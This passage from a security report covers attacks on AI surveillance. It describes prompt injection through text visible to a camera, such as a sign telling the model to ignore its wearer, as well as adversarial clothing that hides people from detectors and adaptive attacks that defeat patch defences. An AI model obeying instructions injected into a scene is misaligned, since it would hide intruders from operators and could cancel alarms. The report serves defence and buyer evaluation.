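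Ordinary software has a similar problem when text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands separate from data. A language model has no equally reliable separation, because it interprets both through the same process. Disconnecting the system from the internet doesn't stop the attack, since the attacker's text enters through the camera.

False text can also mislead a model without acting as an instruction. A jacket with "SECURITY" on the back may make the model describe an intruder as a guard, but it may fool a human operator too. Text that tells the system to ignore the wearer is different, because a person watching the screen would probably find it suspicious.

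The possible damage depends on what the system can do. A false description may mislead one operator, while text in stored footage could affect a search weeks later. If the model can cancel alarms or open gates, an injected instruction could have a direct physical effect. SINTRA warns that attackers could use AI agents with extensive permissions to carry out harmful actions and spread through a network.

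Distance limits the attack, as it does for printed patterns. In the camera picture described earlier, a letter 10 centimetres high would be about 10 pixels high at 10 metres and 3 pixels at 30 metres. The model probably couldn't read a badge at the far end of a yard, but it might read a large sign or lettering on the side of a van.

SINTRA's design restricts the language model to a fixed report form. Other software monitors the model's output for signs of injection, repeated implausible statements and sudden drops in confidence. Links from the reports to the recordings could also expose an invented event, but these links are weaker against omissions because a report that leaves out an intruder contains no false statement to check.

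A safer arrangement would let the ordinary detector raise alarms by itself and let the language model add a description but not cancel the alarm. The model should also not have permission to unlock doors. An injected instruction could then still produce a misleading description, but the operator would see the alarm and the live picture.

SINTRA reports no tests of prompt injection through a scene, so its work can't be used to estimate how often the attack would succeed against surveillance software. A direct test would show a surveillance product the same person with a blank board, a board with harmless text and a board with an instruction, then compare how often the product reported the person in each case.

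### Idaho National Laboratory's nuclear scenarios

Idaho National Laboratory has considered how such attacks might affect nuclear sites. The table separates what its researchers built from what they only described.

| Scenario | Year | Built or described |
|---|---|---|
| A face recognition system mistakes an intruder with a small sticker on their face for an employee | 2020 | Described |
| Poisoned intrusion detection misses an intruder or produces too many alarms | 2020 | Described |
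| An attacker imitates a model that interprets reactor data | 2022 | Built with simulator data |
| An attacker changes the labels in a model's training data | 2022 | Built |
| Crafted inputs get someone past an access control system that requires several proofs of identity | 2022 | Described; the summary doesn't say whether it was built |
| An attacker makes video surveillance of nuclear material perform a different task | 2022 | Described; the summary doesn't say whether it was built |

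Eggers and Sample also describe perimeter systems that learn, while the site is operating, what normal sensor readings look like. This could let an attacker poison the model without logging in to anything. Someone who often walked close to the fence during the learning period might teach the system that the resulting readings are normal. The laboratory did not test this. A site could reduce the risk by having staff check what happened at the fence before using the readings for training.

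The 2022 project is stronger evidence about models in general than about site protection. University teams in Georgia and Idaho each successfully attacked a machine-learning model, but the confirmed examples in the table did not involve a working camera or door. Students wrote most of the accompanying stories about how attackers might use these methods. The project's leader, Chris Spirito, acknowledged that many of the events in the stories may be unlikely to succeed.

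Spirito and colleagues recommend that sites protect the places where they store data and train models, and that they check both the data and the finished model before use. They also want security staff to include attacks on AI in their incident response plans, and regulators to oversee how models are designed and tested. Much of this is ordinary security applied earlier, to the companies and computers that produce the model.

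Eggers and Sample judged attacks on AI much less likely than simpler cyber or physical attacks, but expected them to become more common between 2023 and 2030. In a Sandia position paper, *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, Wendt also found little evidence of open attacks but expected them to become common soon. Wendt compared the problem to the early years of cybersecurity and argued that defenders would need a set of techniques because no single defence would solve it.

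## What attackers have done to working security systems

The prominent attacks on working cameras since 2021 have looked much more like ordinary hacking than like the attacks on AI that Eggers and Sample expected. Where investigators could tell how the attackers got in, the attackers had used exposed or guessed passwords, or software flaws that the manufacturer had often fixed years earlier. They mostly used the cameras to watch, which does not in itself disable a site's protection or let anyone in.

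### The Verkada breach of 2021

The American company Verkada sells cameras, door controllers and sensors and manages them through its own cloud service. In March 2021, a small group of hackers got into the system its support staff used to maintain customers' cameras. A Swiss member of the group told the Associated Press, in an interview published by Fortune (2021), that they had found valid credentials for a "super" administrator account online. The group claimed that it had no state or commercial backing and was acting partly for fun.

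The US government's later complaint, as reported by the security company Duo, describes an extra step in which the hacker got into a support account and then used a flaw in the support server to gain "Super Admin" rights. Verkada said in a statement quoted by SecureWorld (2021) that the attackers had access from 7 March to about noon on 9 March, and that credentials taken from the server let them bypass two-factor login. In each version the weak point was in the vendor's systems, so strong customer passwords gave no protection against this attack.

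The FTC, the American regulator that took action against Verkada, says the hacker had access to more than 150,000 live cameras. The actual use of that access was much narrower, according to Verkada's *Security Update* (2021) and its incident report, *Summary*.

| What the hackers reached or did | Number |
|---|---|
| Live cameras they could have watched | More than 150,000 |
| Customers whose video or images they accessed | 97 of about 6,000 (95 in the first count) |
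| Cameras to which they sent commands | 25, at six customers |
| Door controllers with signs of access or tampering | None |

Verkada had an obvious interest in reporting a small number, but outsiders checked parts of its account. Verkada reported in April that Mandiant, a security firm it had hired, had reached findings consistent with its own. Logs from Okta, a customer that sells login software, also contradicted the attacker's claim to have a command line inside Okta's network. Okta replied in *A CSO's perspective on the recent Verkada cyber attack* (2021) that the attacker had spent eight minutes downloading old footage of its office entrances and had run no commands on its devices.

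The same access could have been more useful to someone planning a burglary. Hunton's *FTC Announces Proposed Settlement with Security Camera Firm*, a law firm's summary of the case, lists floor plans, audio recordings and Wi-Fi credentials among the data the hacker could allegedly access. A floor plan and a live view of the entrance would help an intruder choose a route and a time.

The breach also left some sites without cameras. Graham-Cumming of the internet company Cloudflare explained in *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack* that his company shut down the cameras in all its offices to prevent further access. The cameras covered entrances and exits at offices in five cities, all of which had been closed for almost a year. Shutting them down was sensible, but it might also have helped an attacker who wanted the cameras off.

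### Operation CameraSwarm

The Verkada hackers reached their cameras through one company, but in the summer of 2026 someone took over thousands of separate cameras, made by the Chinese manufacturer Dahua, in about five weeks. The security company Hunt.io found out because the operator had accidentally left the attacking server's files open to the internet. Hunt.io copied the files on 23 July and described them in *Operation CameraSwarm* (2026).

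| How the operator reached the devices | Devices |
|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | 12,324 |
| Authentication bypasses in cameras without the latest updates | 1,923 |
| Dahua's cloud service, using only the camera's serial number | 283 |
| Hunt.io's total of "unique devices" | More than 14,530 |

The total of 14,530 is a good estimate of the campaign's size but not an exact count of cameras. It is the sum of the three categories, so any device that appears in two of them is counted twice. It is plausible that none does, because the password-guessing program gave up on a device after five failures and left it for another method. However, Hunt.io counted internet addresses in the largest category. Several cameras can share an address, and an internet provider can change a camera's address from one week to the next.

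The cameras' locations are less certain than the headlines suggest. Hunt.io's title places more than 14,000 of them "across Ukraine and Russia", and SecurityWeek's *Threat Actor Hacks 14,000 IP Cameras in Ukraine and Russia* repeats this, but Hunt.io also writes that the largest single batch of guessed passwords came mainly from Mexican and Vietnamese internet providers. The evidence is better for the cameras that the operator entered through the authentication bypasses, because the operator sorted these into folders by location. The folders labelled as Ukrainian hold about 1,660 of some 1,920 cameras (86%).

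The logs also provide some of the missing evidence about how much effort ordinary hacking takes. One evening the operator tried the same list of about 55,000 addresses three times, with success rates of zero, 0.044% and 0.38%. More than a third of the 24 logged runs produced nothing. But the 0.38% run yielded about 210 cameras, and the failed attempts used only some computer time. An intruder at a fence with the same success rate would need about 260 attempts, on average, to get in once.

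Dahua had issued fixes for the two bypass flaws in October 2021, more than four and a half years before the campaign. On each of the 1,923 cameras the operator entered through these flaws, the attack software added a hidden account. The account remains after a change of the administrator's password and, on most versions of the camera's software, after a factory reset.

Nobody has established what the operator wanted. The software saved pictures from the cameras and deleted those that were both dark and featureless, which suggests the operator wanted usable views. Hunt.io has moderate confidence that the operator meant to pass the access to someone else, partly because the files include recovery codes that another person could use. The devices included door-entry intercoms, but Hunt.io doesn't describe the operator opening any doors. The evidence for the break-ins is strong because it comes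 from the attacker's own records, although only one company has reported it.

### Cameras in wartime

The purpose is much clearer when states hack cameras, but outsiders can check less of the evidence.

On 28 February 2026, an Israeli air strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, at his compound in Tehran. The Financial Times then reported, citing unnamed sources, that Israel had hacked nearly all of the city's traffic cameras years earlier. According to CTech's *Hacked Tehran traffic cameras fed Israeli intelligence before strike on Khamenei*, which relays the report, encrypted footage went to servers in Israel. One camera near the compound showed where bodyguards and drivers parked, when they arrived and whom they escorted. Analysts used such details to work out each person's routine.

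*The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) says the Financial Times reported that live intelligence from the cameras and mobile phone networks helped confirm that Khamenei's meeting was going ahead. But two people familiar with the operation also told the newspaper that an American human source had supplied this confirmation, and the cameras were one of hundreds of sources of data. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much difference the cameras made. Officials who speak anonymously after a successful operation may also exaggerate what their side can do, or draw attention to cameras to protect a human source.

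If the report is right, the attackers used the city's traffic cameras, which happened to have a view of the people the compound's guards were protecting. The guards could not have prevented this by securing their own cameras.

Iran seems to have tried something similar. The Israeli security company Check Point reported in *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026) that attempts to break into cameras rose sharply from 28 February. The targets were in Israel, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus, with similar activity in Lebanon. The attackers tried to exploit five flaws that Hikvision and Dahua had already fixed in their products. Check Point thinks Iran wanted to see where its missiles landed and, in some cases, to look at targets before firing.

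Check Point counted attempts, so its report doesn't show how many cameras Iran controlled. Check Point (2026) slides also give a 1,200% rise in the targeting of Hikvision cameras in Israel during the war of June 2025, which is thirteen times as many attempts, but the number of successes is unknown. The attribution to Iran depends on the company's knowledge of which rented servers and commercial privacy services Iranian hackers use. Check Point also matches earlier waves of activity to political events, such as an American commander's visit to Israel in January, but that month was so tense that an analyst could find an event to match almost any date.

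Security Management's *Nation-States Use Compromised Surveillance Cameras for Targeting, Report Says* reports that Yossi Karadi, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said Iranian forces took control of a street camera outside the Weizmann Institute of Science in June 2025, just before a missile hit the building. This claim is easier to assess than the Tehran report because Karadi spoke on the record, but he represented one side in the war.

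In July 2026, the Dutch intelligence services AIVD and MIVD warned in *Russian state actors are compromising IP cameras* that at least one Russian service was spying through cameras in the Netherlands, other EU and NATO countries, and Ukraine. The attackers looked for cameras with factory passwords, old software and unchanged settings. They then ran image recognition software on the footage to pick out military vehicles and their loads. This AI helped them search far more video than people could watch. The cameras' own AI models, if they had any, played no part in the attacks.

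AIVD and MIVD say Russia has used footage from hacked cameras in Ukraine in attempts to kill soldiers and destroy equipment. They had not observed Russia using the footage for military attacks anywhere else. The Record's *NATO logistics, Ukrainian troops are top subjects of Russian camera hacks* adds that the services had found a small number of hacked cameras along military routes in the Netherlands, and that Moscow has repeatedly denied hacking Western countries. The advisory's conclusions come from secret intelligence, so readers have to rely on the services' judgement. The services do know the method well, since Dutch intelligence once hacked security cameras itself to watch a Russian hacking group, according to Censys' *Inside Russia’s Camera-Hacking Espionage Campaign*.

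Other governments have described the same campaign or similar ones. Security Management's *Joint Advisory Warns of Russian Campaign* reports that more than 20 agencies issued a warning in 2025 about Russian military intelligence hacking the cameras of Western logistics and technology companies. In January 2024, Ukrainian officials said that Russian-linked hackers were using cameras in Kyiv to observe air defences and possible targets. The general practice is hard to doubt when so many governments report it, even though most of them support Ukraine and some will have shared the same intelligence.

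### Disabling protection and getting inside

Uren also relays a Financial Times claim from the war with Iran that a cyber operation disrupted mobile phones near Khamenei's compound so that his bodyguards couldn't receive a warning. In site-protection terms, this was an attack on response. Even if someone elsewhere had detected the aircraft in time, the guards would not have known. The claim has the same anonymous sourcing as the one about the traffic cameras.

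General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a broader claim in public, saying that space and cyber operations had "disrupted communications and sensor networks" in Iran. In the remarks Uren quotes, Caine did not specify the sensors, and he was describing his own side's success. Uren also writes that US Cyber Command helped blind Iranian air defences during a strike on nuclear facilities in 2025. In January 2026, cyber operations caused a blackout while American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A blackout can stop cameras, lights and door readers simultaneously if a site lacks backup power.

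These are the reported cases closest to a cyber-enabled physical attack, and they support the concern that attackers who compromise one shared network can defeat several layers of security at once. But they are poor evidence about warehouses or power stations, because the attackers had air forces, years of preparation and, in Iran, human sources, and they needed to confuse the defenders for only a few hours. Uren points out that Iran shut down the internet nationwide about four hours into the attack, which may have cut off some of the attackers' access.

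None of the attacks from Verkada to the Dutch warning is known to have let an intruder through a hacked door. Sandia's researchers did this at a test site, and the Chinese tax fraudsters fooled a face recognition system to get into a government computer system, not a building. The incidents are strong evidence that ordinary hacking gets attackers into cameras, and into far more of them than a patterned coat could fool, but much weaker evidence that hackers then walk into guarded sites. They also hardly test layered protection, because most of these attackers only wanted to watch and never had to get past a fence sensor or a guard.

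Some break-ins of this kind may still be unknown. If an intruder uses a falsely registered badge, as in the Sandia test, the owner may discover a theft weeks later and suspect an employee. The public knows so much about the Verkada breach partly because the hackers talked to reporters, and it knows about CameraSwarm because the operator made a careless mistake.

### Whether AI makes the hacking cheaper

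AI may also reduce the effort of ordinary hacking. Uren reviewed several security companies' reports in March 2026 and concluded that attackers were using AI to do familiar things faster, such as writing convincing deceptive emails. CrowdStrike, one of the companies, found that intruders took an average of half an hour to move from the first computer they entered to another part of the network. The average had already fallen from almost 100 minutes in 2021 to 48 minutes a year earlier, so AI alone can't explain the decline. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD gave a general warning in September that AI was accelerating cyberattacks. These findings concern ordinary computer networks, not site-protection systems, though the two often share operating systems. The CameraSwarm operator spent part of the campaign adapting other people's programs, and AI coding tools could plausibly shorten that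 work.

### Why a hiding pattern might leave no trace

None of these incidents involved an adversarial patch or patterned garment. This is evidence against the view that the AI model is the weak point, but it is weaker than it first appears because hacking and patterns leave very different traces.

A hacker who logs in to a server usually leaves a record of the login. Okta could reconstruct eight minutes of an attacker's activity from such records. A pattern that hides an intruder from the AI raises no alarm, so the only trace may be the footage. Someone has to know which night to check and review the footage before the system records over it.

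If an investigator does find the footage and sees that the detector missed the intruder, they would have good reason to assume it was an ordinary error, because detectors also miss people in ordinary clothes. At the invented site at the start of the report, the detector missed 3 of 20 staged intruders, or 15%, at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose there are 100,000 intrusions at sites like this one, and 100 of the intruders wear a pattern that works 80% of the time. The detectors would miss 80 intruders in patterned clothing and 14,985 in ordinary clothing, so only about one missed intruder in 190 would have worn a pattern.

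The intruder's clothing could change those odds. A coat covered in garish blotches would make an investigator curious, but clothing that resembles camouflage, or the cartoon T-shirt used in the backdoor experiment, probably would not. Criminals also wear odd clothes for other reasons, and few police officers or insurers would connect the clothes to the detector.

A site that kept the footage and a copy of the detector could check at little expense whether an intruder's clothing had caused the detector to miss them. Staff would run the footage through the detector twice, first unaltered and then with the clothing digitally replaced by a plain colour. If the "person" score stayed low in the second run, darkness, distance or posture would be a more likely explanation. If it rose sharply, for example from 0.3 to 0.8, the pattern would be the most likely cause. One such result wouldn't prove intent,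 because an ordinary print can occasionally confuse a detector. Coincidence would be a much less likely explanation if several intruders wore the same print.

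## Whether defences built into the model withstand an informed attacker

A camera maker can make its detector harder to fool by training it on attacked images, adding software that finds and covers suspicious regions, or using a certified method, which guarantees a result for any patch up to a stated size. The first two often work well against patterns designed for an undefended detector, but an attacker who buys the same product can design a pattern that defeats its defence too.

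### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds an opponent to ordinary training. For each photograph, the software first searches for the small change that causes the largest error, then adjusts the detector to get the changed photograph right:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel

Here x is the photograph, y the correct boxes, θ the detector's settings, δ the change and L the size of the error. The limit ε is usually tiny. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the 2025 shirt and trousers, tested a detector trained with a limit of 4 out of 255 brightness levels.

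The method relies on real attacks resembling those used in training. It adds no delay once the detector is in use, but training takes much longer. If the search for an attack takes ten steps, the software has to run each photograph through the detector about 11 times instead of once.

How much normal accuracy a defence sacrifices depends on the detector. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured an average precision of 96.0% for an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary pedestrian photographs, compared with 96.2% for the standard version. They replaced a large part of YOLOv8's network because its tradeoff between normal accuracy and resistance to attack was so severe. After training, the modified detector reached only 66% on the same photographs.

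A maker can also train on patches instead of faint noise. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors (2026)* describes repeated rounds of this training with YOLOv10. In each round, the researchers designed a patch against the current detector, then trained the detector to resist it. The detectors became more resistant over the rounds, but the patches also did more damage. When a trained detector faced a patch from a later round, its training restored only part of its normal performance.

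### Finding and covering suspicious regions

Masking software searches the picture for a pattern and blurs, deletes or fills in that region before the picture reaches the detector. The detector can stay the same. One method, LGS, measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ and smooths the areas where they differ most. Jedi searches for areas with unusually varied pixel values. SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained on examples of patches, while NutNet searches for regions that differ from ordinary images.

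These methods assume that the pattern looks different from the rest of the scene, and that enough of the person remains visible after the software covers the pattern. Covering an ordinary striped shirt by mistake may do little harm, because the detector can still use the wearer's outline, but covering the whole person would hide an intruder.

Defences built into the model often reduce its accuracy on ordinary images only slightly. In Zhang, Chang and colleagues' tests, Jedi reduced Faster R-CNN's average precision on ordinary photographs from 96.2% to 92.7%, and SAC left it unchanged. The defences' computing time varies far more. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, and in that time a camera running at 10 frames a second would record 300 more.

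### How a certified method checks one image

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a certified defence for classifiers, which give the whole picture one label instead of drawing boxes around objects. Suppose a classifier at a door labels each picture "person", "dog" or "empty". The picture is 224 pixels square, and an intruder may carry a patch that takes up as much as 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture.

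The software doesn't know where the patch is, so it needs a set of masks that will cover the patch wherever it appears. With six mask positions in each direction, it calculates:

distance between masks = (224 − 32 + 1) / 6, rounded up = 33 pixels

width of each mask = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels

Neighbouring masks overlap by 31 pixels, so a 32-pixel patch that sticks out of one mask lies entirely inside the next. Six positions across and six down give 36 masks. The software applies one mask at a time and records the classifier's answer. If the answers differ, it keeps each mask that produced a minority answer in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn.

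| Regions covered | Classifier's answers | Software's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Each mask alone | 34 "empty", 1 "dog", 1 "person" | Check "dog" and "person" |
| The "dog" mask plus each mask in turn | 35 "dog", 1 "person" | Reject "dog" |
| The "person" mask plus each mask in turn | 36 "person" | Accept "person" |

The patch can't change the final label if the classifier would label the clean picture "person" under every pair of masks. There are 666 pairs, including each mask paired with itself. If all 36 first-round labels agree, they are correct, because one of them comes from the mask that covers the patch and must be "person".

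If the answers disagree, a wrong minority answer cannot pass the second round, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the answer "person". If "person" is itself in the minority, the mask that covers the patch produces 36 matching answers, so the software accepts "person". This reasoning holds however the attacker designed the patch.

However, a laboratory needs the clean picture and its correct label to check all 666 combinations, so it can certify some of its test pictures but not a live one. Unanimous answers on a live picture rule out a successful patch only if the clean version would have passed the check.

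On a standard test with 1,000 categories, the defence by Xiang and colleagues gave the right answer for 83.9% of ordinary pictures, compared with 84.8% without it. It guaranteed the right answer for 62.1% of pictures against a patch covering 2% of the picture, but for only 20.5% against a patch 112 pixels square, which covers a quarter. With 36 masks, each image took 672 milliseconds, so the software could check about one frame in seven of video running at 10 frames a second. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds but guaranteed the right answer for only 44.3% of pictures.

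### Why the guarantee is weaker for detectors

A classifier should give the same answer wherever the software puts the mask, but a detector may draw several boxes or none, and a mask over one person can legitimately remove that person's box. The software therefore can't treat every disagreement between masked images as a sign of attack.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by drawing horizontal and vertical lines across the picture. It covers each side of each line in turn and runs the detector on the other side. With 30 lines in each direction, this produces 120 partly covered pictures. Some of these contain none of the patch, so the detector may find the person there. The software keeps the boxes that it found only in the partly covered pictures and merges those that belong to the same object.

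The resulting guarantee is that at least one correctly labelled box will cover a stated part of the person. It doesn't ensure an accurate box around the whole body or prevent an attacker from creating false boxes. A partial box would be enough for an alarm that responds to any person inside the fence, but might be less useful for a tracker.

The guarantee also covers only some people and objects. An earlier method, *DetectorGuard (2021)*, could certify about 30% of objects in one collection of photographs and 10% in another, even when a patch covering 1% of the picture was far from the object. *ObjectSeeker* certified two to six times as many objects and reduced normal performance by about 1%.

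*ObjectSeeker* assumes that the patch doesn't cover the whole object, since even a human couldn't recognise something completely hidden. Full-body patterned clothing weakens that justification, because a guard can easily see the wearer even though the pattern covers most of the body.

Someone 20 metres away might occupy 85 by 25 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 picture. That is 0.1% of the picture, well below a 1% limit on patch size. But a mask that covers the person's clothing leaves little more than the head, hands and feet visible, and even less if they wear a patterned hat. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise protection against patches covering 1% of the picture, even though the guarantee applied to hardly anyone in adversarial clothing.

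### The ranking in the 2025 benchmark

Researchers usually test their own defence against patches they choose themselves, which makes results hard to compare. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (ICCV 2025), Zheng, Sun and colleagues tested 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods on 11 detectors, including Faster R-CNN, a transformer-based detector and several versions of YOLO. This produced 94 patches, which they pasted into photographs to make 94,000 test images.

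The main comparison covers nine uncertified defences and patches meant to hide people. The table gives each defence's average precision for people, averaged over the tests, and its lowest score.

| Defence | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Adyolo | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% |
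| Zmask | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12.0% |
| No defence | 30.7% | – |

All nine defences helped on average. The top three are too close for their order to mean much, but NutNet had the highest minimum score and was among the fastest. PAD is too slow for live video.

Some defences depended heavily on the patches used to train them. On one type of patch, SAC reached an average precision of only 4%. After Zheng and colleagues retrained it on their larger collection, which did not include that type, its average precision rose to 71%. Retraining SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard raised their scores by an average of 15 percentage points. Makers can therefore improve a defence by adding training examples, but it can fail badly on a new design.

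The researchers also printed 30 patches and photographed 540 scenes with a phone from 3 to 9 metres away. Defences that did well on pasted patches generally did well on these photographs too, except PAD, which tended to mistake people for patches and cover them. The defences did worst when the patch was turned no more than about 30 degrees from the camera. Zheng and colleagues did not test patterns printed on clothing, which they left for future work.

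Against one known patch attack on YOLOv3, NutNet reached 87% and *ObjectSeeker* 69%. Of the two, however, only *ObjectSeeker* offers a guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

The benchmark's main ranking has an important limitation. The attackers knew the detector but did not design their patches to get past the defence.

### What changes when the attacker knows the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses software to search for a pattern that fools the detector and the defence together. Some defences make this harder because they include a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to delete a region, and the attacker can't work out from that decision how to change each pixel. The attacker can often get around this by calculating the changes as if that step left the picture unchanged.

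Zhang and colleagues' filmed test shows how much difference an adaptive attack can make. They designed one outfit against an ordinary Faster R-CNN, another against the adversarially trained version, and a third against both of those detectors as well as a detector with a defence called FNC, which limits unusually strong signals inside the network.

| Detector tested | Outfit for the ordinary detector | Outfit for the trained detector | Outfit for all three |
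|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% missed | 68% missed | 96% missed |
| Adversarially trained | 5% missed | 77% missed | 65% missed |

Adversarial training was a near-complete defence only against the first outfit the researchers filmed. When they designed an outfit with the training in mind, the trained detector missed the wearer in more than three-quarters of frames.

The third outfit also makes it harder for a site to rely on keeping its defence secret. It succeeded in at least 65% of frames against each of nine defences, although the researchers designed it against only two of them. From the front, it succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence.

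These defences could still be useful to a site with a good alarm rule. If the trained detector finds the wearer in 23% of frames, and detections are independent from frame to frame, the 5-in-10 rule described earlier would have about a 79% chance of raising an alarm within 25 seconds. Clustered detections could change that figure considerably.

LGS shows how an adaptive test can change the benchmark's ranking. It came fourth in 2025 and more than doubled the undefended score. But when Zhang, Chang and colleagues designed a patch to get past it, Faster R-CNN's average precision was 25% with LGS and 37% without a defence. *DetectorGuard* had already warned in 2021 that an informed attacker could defeat LGS.

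Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, but the main paper shows the results only in a chart. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD resisted the attacks well. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's success to its large, complex model, which makes an effective pattern hard to calculate. That protection is useful, but another attacker may find an easier way to calculate one.

Jedi resists informed attackers because evading it requires a less varied pattern, which is also less effective. But Jedi worked mainly against small patches. In Zhang, Chang and colleagues' simulated test of full-body patterned clothing, Jedi raised the standard detector's average precision only from 0.2% to 2.3%.

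### A stronger defence in 2026

Zhang, Chang and colleagues combined masking with adversarial training. Their software separates the picture into fine and coarse detail and blurs regions where the detail is unusually strong. It does this at several scales, because the detail on a shirt looks finer in the picture when its wearer is far away. An adversarially trained detector then examines the results.

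Each method is meant to counter attacks that the other misses. The masking software can miss a faint pattern, but such a pattern should have little effect on the trained detector. A pattern strong enough to fool that detector should be easier for the masking software to find. The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision under simulated adaptive attacks.

| Attack | No defence | Masking only | Training only | Both |
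|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a board | 37% | 59% | 55% | 88% |
| Patch on a T-shirt | 9% | 60% | 10% | 62% |
| Clothing with a repeating pattern | 0.2% | 16% | 29% | 70% |
| Camouflage-style clothing | 0.3% | 5% | 40% | 55% |

The combination did much better against clothing than either method alone. Its average over these four attacks was about 22 percentage points higher than the best earlier defence's, even though the earlier defences used the same trained detector. The weakest result was against camouflage-style clothing, which uses a limited set of colours and so has less of the strong detail that the masking software detects. On another detector, FCOS, the combination reached only 32% against this clothing.

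The researchers tried three patch attacks on their defence, including one that kept the pattern's contrast low, and reported the one that did the most damage. This is a serious test, but they were attacking their own defence, and an outside team might find a better method.

Their mathematical argument also has a gap. They prove that a small change to the pixels produces only weak detail, then conclude that weak detail must mean a small change. But a large area of one plain colour can change the pixels a great deal and contain almost no detail except at its edges. Only the tests, therefore, support the claim that the defence resists faint patterns.

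The full defence took 56.8 milliseconds per image, compared with 22.5 for the detector alone. At 10 frames a second per camera, the graphics processor could handle one camera instead of four. Normal accuracy on pedestrian photographs stayed at about 96%, but average precision on a broader test with many kinds of object fell from 0.374 to 0.349.

The combination also reached 100% on 192 frames of each of two filmed outfits, but the designers had targeted an undefended detector. Adversarial training alone reached 99% and 100% on the same footage. The earlier clothing study, also led by Wei Zhang, found that this training works well until someone designs clothes to defeat it.

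### What a buyer could ask a vendor to demonstrate

Vendors could quote several impressive figures from this research, but they do not all come from attackers who knew about the defence.

| Result | Did the attacker know the defence? | Real printed patterns? |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard lead the 2025 ranking | No | No |
| The trained detector misses an outfit in 5% of frames | No | Yes |
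| The trained detector misses an outfit in 77% of frames | Yes | Yes |
| The 2026 combination keeps 55% to 88% average precision | Yes | No |
| The 2026 combination reaches 100% on filmed clothing | No | Yes |
| *PatchCleanser* guarantees 62% of pictures | Covers every attacker within its size limit | No |

None of these defences has withstood real clothing designed to defeat it. A buyer can ask the vendor to pay for a test against such clothing. An outside laboratory could adapt the trial of commercial products proposed earlier, using full-body clothing designed to defeat both the detector and its defence. Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that many apparent improvements in defence disappear when the camera, distance or form of pattern changes, so the laboratory should use the buyer's camera and site conditions.

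The vendor should also report how often the system raises false alarms and how often it misses people in ordinary clothes, with the defence on and off, and how many cameras each server can handle with it on. Otherwise a vendor could demonstrate a strong defence that the site would later have to turn off because it was too slow.

If the vendor advertises a certified defence, the buyer should ask how large a patch it covers, how many patches it allows, and for what share of people the guarantee holds, and whether that share includes anyone whose clothing is the patch. The laboratory would need to repeat the adaptive test after a major update to the detector, because a new clothing design may succeed against the updated model even if the old one fails.

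## Whether device security and regulation close the ordinary routes

A detector that withstands every known adversarial pattern still gives no protection if an attacker can log in to the camera and switch it off. Engineers understand that problem much better than they do adversarial clothing, and the standard safeguards against it are old. Each safeguard stops some attacks and has no effect on others.

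| Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A unique password for each device, and multi-factor login | Guessing factory passwords, or reusing a stolen one | An authentication bypass, which skips the login |
| A separate network for security equipment | Reaching a camera from the internet or an office computer | An attacker already on that network, or one who comes in through the maker's cloud |
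| Signed firmware and secure start-up | Installing altered software on the device | A flaw in the maker's genuine software |
| Prompt updates | Flaws the maker has fixed | Flaws nobody has reported, and accounts an attacker added earlier |
| Restricted cloud access | Reaching a device through the maker's service | Attacks from inside the site |
| Checks for unexpected accounts | An intruder keeping access for months | An intruder who uses a real employee's account or needs only a few minutes |

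Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough. It protects only the logins where someone has turned it on. The Verkada hackers got around it with credentials from the company's support server.

A separate network puts the cameras and door controllers behind a firewall, which blocks connections that its rules don't allow. An attacker who infects an office computer then can't reach the cameras directly, and one who takes over a camera on an outside wall can't easily reach the office. But separation depends on every link into the network, and Sandia's researchers entered their isolated test site through a remote bunker.

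Firmware is the built-in software that runs a device. To sign it, the maker calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the software, and signs the hash with a private key. Before installing an update, the camera recalculates the hash and uses the maker's public key to check the signature. Secure start-up repeats this check whenever the camera turns on. A small program stored permanently in the chip checks the next piece of software before running it, and each piece then checks the one after it.

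These checks have two gaps. An attacker could install an old but genuine version with a known flaw, unless the camera also rejects versions older than its current one. An attacker could also exploit a flaw while the camera is running, after the start-up checks have finished.

None of the six safeguards affects someone in an adversarial T-shirt, because the camera and its software are working as the maker intended.

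### How a camera signs its video

Signed video applies the same method to footage. The camera keeps a private key in a protected chip, calculates a hash of every frame, and signs the hashes in groups:

Hᵢ = hash(frame i)

Sₖ = sign(H₁, H₂, …, Hₙ, k, time, Sₖ₋₁)

Here n is the number of frames in a group, k is the group's number and Sₖ₋₁ is the previous group's signature. The camera sends Sₖ with the video. The recorder hashes the frames it receives and uses the camera's public key to check that the camera signed the same hashes.

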